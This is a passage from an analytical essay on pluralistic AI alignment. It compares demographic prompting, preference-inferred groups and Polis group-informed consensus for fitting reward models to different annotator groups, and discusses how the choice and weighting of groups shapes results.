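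The ranking of groups should be interpreted with care because the method depends on the scale of the rewards. A reward gap of 0.1 between two answers becomes a split of 52 to 48, while a gap of 2 becomes 88 to 12. Two models with these gaps would rank the answers identically, but only the first would appear to match an almost evenly divided group. Part of the apparent bias may therefore reflect how divided each group is. The failure of prompting is easier to interpret. It means that a developer who wants a reward model to follow a group probably has to train it on that group's comparisons.

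General language models give more mixed results. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available traits on five tasks and five models. Agreement with annotators was measured by weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On toxicity, Mistral-7B's agreement rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotators' political affiliation and whether they were LGBTQ. On politeness, adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

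The best results usually came from one to three traits, and the full set did worse. Selecting the best combination exaggerates this pattern, because eight traits can form 56 combinations of three but only one of eight, so the best trio has many more chances to do well by luck. A developer would also need human labels to find the right traits for each task and model, and prompting was supposed to replace those labels.

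*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested which groups' ratings models predict better when the prompt includes a demographic trait. It compared 23 open-weight models' predicted ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy with those of real annotators in each group. Without any traits in the prompt, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. In models without instruction tuning, adding a trait improved predictions for every group. In instruction-tuned models, it improved predictions for White annotators and men, but worsened them for Black and Asian annotators and for women.

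The largest losses were on offensiveness. Black annotators' average rating was 0.052 above the overall mean on a scale from 0 to 1, but naming the group raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's average rating was almost equal to the overall mean, but naming them raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models' predictions seem to reflect a stereotype that these groups take offence more easily. A developer who used such predictions in a max-min objective could protect a group from answers that its members don't mind.

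There is a case for using model estimates when human data are very scarce. In a test on toxicity, *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports that one model estimate of a gender group's average view was about as accurate as the average of three to five labels from the group's members. If members' individual labels have variance $V$ and a model's estimate has a fixed bias $b$, then $k$ human labels have the lower expected squared error once

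$$\frac{V}{k}<b^2$$

People do better than the model once the developer can ask more than about five of them, and querying the model again doesn't remove its bias. Gender may also be an easy case, because if men and women give similar ratings, a good estimate of the overall average will suit both.

### Groups inferred from choices

The alternative is to group annotators by their past judgements. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of describing a person to a model that predicted that person's remaining ratings. They measured each description's usefulness by how much it lowered the prediction loss.

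A person's past ratings were the most useful, followed by a value profile, a short text about the person's values that a language model wrote from those ratings. In the four large datasets, the profile kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. Demographic traits usually added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation predicted answers well. Results for the chatbot preferences in PRISM were too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

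Sorensen and colleagues then formed groups with a method like expectation-maximization clustering, except that each group had a written description. They measured how well each of 100 candidate value profiles predicted every person's ratings, kept the two, four or eight profiles that worked best together, and assigned each person to the best-fitting one. These groups predicted ratings better than the best trait grouping of comparable size. On conversation safety and political opinions, two groups kept 60% and 51% of the useful information. On hate speech and moral judgements, the groups kept less, which may mean that people's views on those topics don't fall into a few types.

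Inferred groups have an advantage in this comparison because the method assigns each person to a group using that person's own ratings. A developer may know a new user's age, but can't tell which inferred group the user belongs to without a rating history. The evidence still favours inferred groups for fitting group rewards to annotators who have each made many choices.

Clusters inferred from preferences are harder to defend in public than demographic groups. People can say whether a model treats older women badly, and a developer can look up their share of the population in a census. But people don't know that they belong to cluster 3, so they can't object on its behalf. A written profile helps by giving the cluster a meaning, but a language model wrote it, and the members may not recognize themselves in it.

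An annotator's inferred group can also change. The annotator in the earlier example, who picked the spiritual reply on two of three prompts, had a 64% probability of belonging to the group that prefers it. One more secular choice would lower that probability to 22%. New prompts, a different number of clusters or a retrained model can move many annotators between groups at once. A developer then can't easily tell whether a higher reward for the worst-off group reflects a real improvement or a change in its members.

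### Group-informed consensus

Polis, an open-source survey tool, uses inferred groups to look for agreement. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on statements by others. The software groups people who vote alike, then scores each statement $c$ by its group-informed consensus:

$$G(c)=\prod_g\frac{A_g(c)+1}{n_g(c)+2}$$

Here $n_g(c)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who voted on the statement, and $A_g(c)$ is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when a group has cast few votes. Because the score multiplies the groups' agreement rates, a statement needs support in every group to score highly.

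Suppose a group of 900 people and a group of 100 vote on two statements. In the large group, 80% support the first statement, compared with 50% in the small one. In both groups, 64% support the second. A pooled vote ranks the first statement higher, with 77% overall support against 64%. Group-informed consensus scores the second slightly higher, at 0.41 against 0.40.

This is Nash welfare with equal group weights, applied to agreement rates instead of rewards. Unlike a fitted reward, an agreement rate has a natural zero. But it measures only how many people agree, so a group that strongly objects to a statement counts the same as one that mildly dislikes it.

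Anthropic used the group-informed consensus score in Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Polis found two opinion groups among them. The researchers used the score to select statements with support in both groups, merged similar ones and reworded the results as principles. They then trained a model with AI feedback based on those principles.

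The groups therefore influenced which principles the model learned from, but training used no separate reward for each group. Groups that agree on a principle can still disagree about responses. Both groups in the grieving user example might agree that a chatbot should comfort people but want different replies. A process that selects for agreement also tends to drop contested statements, where the choice between pooled and group-wise objectives matters most.

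### Overlapping traits and small groups

Everybody has an age, a gender and an ethnicity, so trait groups overlap. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a developer can't simply combine overlapping groups with the usual weighted average, which assumes each person belongs to exactly one group. Max-min training can still take the minimum over overlapping groups, but it may miss people who differ from others on two traits at once.

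Suppose young women and old men all prefer one response, while young men and old women all prefer the other, and the four groups are equally large. Then men, women, young people and old people are each split 50–50, although every individual has a clear preference. The conflict appears only when annotators are grouped by age and gender together.

Grouping annotators by every combination of traits leaves few people in each group. Two genders, three age bands, four ethnic groups and three political leanings make 72 groups, so a study with 1,095 participants would have about 15 people in each. If every participant compared the same two responses once and had no preference between them, the group that seemed most opposed to a given response would, on average, have only three of its 15 members choose it, purely by chance. A developer using a max-min objective could mistake that group for a neglected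 minority.

Even the study by Petrova and colleagues has few observations for many combinations of traits. Combinations of age, ethnicity and politics had a median of 105 observations, and 47% had fewer than 100, while the study's 28 models form 378 possible pairs to compare. In Britain, the largest departure from the prediction based on separate traits was 8.5 percentage points in how often people declared a tie, but some combinations there were very small, including one with 26 observations.

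Weighting the combinations of traits is also difficult. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate a combination's population share by multiplying the shares of its traits, because many countries publish only the shares of individual traits. If half of a population is over 50 and half is religious, this gives 25% for religious people over 50. But if 70% of people over 50 are religious, the true share is 35%.

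Wu and colleagues found that weighting all combinations equally predicted national opinion slightly better than weighting them by these estimated shares. With accurate predictions for each group, the correct population shares would reproduce national opinion exactly, so the result points to errors in the predictions or the shares and doesn't support giving groups equal influence. Wu and colleagues did find larger errors for groups with more weight.

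### Who draws the groups

Whoever defines the groups can change the result without changing anyone's preferences, as happened earlier when the three countries' annotators were regrouped by age. Group-informed consensus has the same weakness. If Polis split the group of 900 into two halves that voted identically, that group would count twice. The first statement would then score 0.32 and the second 0.26, reversing their order.

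The choice of traits matters as much as their number. In the data from Ali and colleagues, gender affected toxicity ratings but politics didn't. A developer who grouped annotators by politics might conclude that people largely agreed about toxicity, while one who grouped them by gender would find a difference. When groups are inferred from annotators' choices, someone still shapes them by picking the prompts and the number of clusters. If most prompts are about politics, the clusters will mostly reflect political differences.

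Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic traits most defensible when they are used to define and audit a population without assuming that its members share a view. This suggests a compromise in which a developer trains on inferred groups and then checks the results for each demographic group. The audit would still need enough annotators in each demographic group, and someone would have to choose which groups to include.

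Recruitment determines how much influence each group has on a pooled reward, even though pooling doesn't require anyone to decide which groups count. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their sample has too few conservatives, older adults and gender minorities, so a pooled reward fitted to it would give those people less influence than their share of the population warrants. Petrova and colleagues recruited roughly equal samples from 22 demographic groups, including supporters of five British parties. Pooling the raw data would give Green voters about as much influence as Labour voters, so Petrova and colleagues reweighted their results to match the census.

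Pooling isn't neutral, but its weights are easier to correct than those of group-wise methods. A developer can recruit a random sample of a chosen population, ask everyone for the same number of comparisons, and weight each person equally. Max-min training and group-informed consensus also require deciding which differences between people deserve a separate group, which can't be done by random sampling.
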